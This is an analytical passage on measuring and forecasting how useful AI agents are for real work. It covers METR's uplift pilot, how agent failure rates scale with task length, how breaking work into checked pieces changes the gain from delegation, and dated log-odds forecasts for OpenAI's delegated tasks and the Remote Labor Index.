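METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, which trains an existing model on new data, run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

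Anthropic released the two models four months apart, so this is a large gain in usefulness for a short period. But it comes from one task whose result a computer can measure, and we can't tell from the design how much either model helps compared with no AI. Such ratios can also exaggerate a small difference in quality. If the people with Opus 4.6 had made most of their progress in the first four hours and very little in the last four, a slightly better model could reach their final result in half the time.

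The method is still promising for forecasts. If METR repeated it with each new model on a varied set of tasks, it would have a series of speed-ups measured in hours of human work, which is much closer to what users care about than a time horizon.

### Whether the risk of failure is constant

How quickly agents become reliable on long work depends partly on how they fail. In the simplest model, an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

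p = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of four-hour tasks would complete 64% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times T, or a little less than a third of it.

METR's measurements don't fit this model. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about ten times for Opus 4.6, where a constant risk would give 3.1. The difference grows at higher reliability:

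| Success rate | Longest task with constant risk | Longest task on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 18 seconds |

*Calculated for Claude Opus 4.6.*

The 18-second figure isn't credible, because a few failures on easy tasks can shift METR's curve a lot. But both columns show that a model with a 12-hour horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter work.

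Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the constant-risk model predicts. One possible reason is that they make many of their fatal mistakes early, for instance by misunderstanding the instructions, and are fairly unlikely to fail once they have started well. Another is that tasks differ in risk. If the risk were constant within every task, but the agent's 50% horizon were two hours for half of all tasks and 100 hours for the other half, then across all tasks the 50% horizon would be 8.3 hours and the 80% horizon 1.4 hours. The ratio between them would be 5.8, about the same as GPT-5's.

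The second explanation has better support. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents usually pass all of their attempts at a task or fail all of them, and OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% across kinds of work. A few early mistakes may also play a part, since a pass-or-fail score for the whole task doesn't record when an agent went wrong.

How people can get reliable work from an agent depends on whether it fails at random or because of the kind of task. If failures were random, a second attempt would raise a 46% success rate to 71%. If agents fail because of the kind of task, a second attempt will mostly fail too, and people will gain more by learning which tasks to do themselves. High reliability would then arrive at different times for different kinds of work. An agent might be 99% reliable at checking training runs long before it is 80% reliable at designing experiments, and an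 overall 80% horizon would be a poor guide to both.

People can also divide a project into pieces and check each one, so that it doesn't depend on one long success. Longer pieces mean fewer checks but fail more often. With a constant hourly risk of failure, a 12-hour horizon and a half-hour check per piece, the best length is about 3.2 hours, and delegating cuts the person's time to 33% of what it was. If the horizon grows to 48 hours, the best length is about 6.2 hours and the person's time falls to 17%. A fourfold increase in the horizon therefore only doubles what the person can get done.

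This may be one reason benchmarks improve faster than usefulness does. The argument applies only to projects that people can divide cleanly. In practice, a longer piece usually takes longer to check, which would make the gain even smaller. When checking takes almost no effort, as with a proof that a computer can verify, there is little reason to divide the work, and a longer horizon is much more useful.

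### Choosing a measure for a dated prediction

The best measure for forecasting usefulness is the success rate on a fixed set of tasks from the workplace in question, along with the time people spend checking the output. Few organizations have such data. Of the public measures, OpenAI's delegated tasks come closest to this for AI research, and the Remote Labor Index does for freelance projects. Epoch's tests have the strictest standard but come from a single small organization.

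METR's time horizons are more useful for estimating the pace of progress than for judging what agents can do at work today. ErnestScribbler found that errors in estimating how long tasks take humans distort the horizons far more than they distort the doubling time. Even the pace may not hold for work that is hard to verify, and OpenAI's internal 80% horizon seems to have grown slowly.

Percentages can't rise past 100, so a forecaster should extend the trend in their log odds, as the Epoch index does. The log odds rose by 1.28 between March and October for OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks, and by 3.31 in just over a year for the Remote Labor Index.

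| Threshold | Trend continues | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 50% of 4–8 hour tasks | late January 2027 | early May 2027 |
| OpenAI, 80% of 4–8 hour tasks | mid-September 2027 | August 2028 |
| Remote Labor Index, 50% | mid-December 2026 | June 2027 |
| Remote Labor Index, 80% | late May 2027 | January 2028 |

*The cautious version assumes that half of OpenAI's gain came from a changed mix of tasks, and treats Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index as a fluke by using 21% instead.*

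Each of these trends is based on two scores, so the true uncertainty is wider than the gap between the columns. The 80% thresholds may also be unreachable for reasons unrelated to AI. Some of OpenAI's tasks are probably impossible, and even a second professional would not always match the first one's work on a freelance project.

A forecaster could use the first row to predict that by June 30, 2027, OpenAI's agents will complete at least half of delegated four- to eight-hour tasks without help, on the same mix of tasks as in October 2026. The forecaster would also need to give a probability and a rule for resolving the prediction if OpenAI stops publishing the figures or changes how it counts success.

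The formula then gives the date when delegation starts saving a particular user time. Someone whose six-hour tasks take two hours to check needs a success rate above 33%, which OpenAI's agents had already reached by October. If checking takes three hours, the threshold rises to 50%, and the user should expect delegation to start saving time between January and May 2027.
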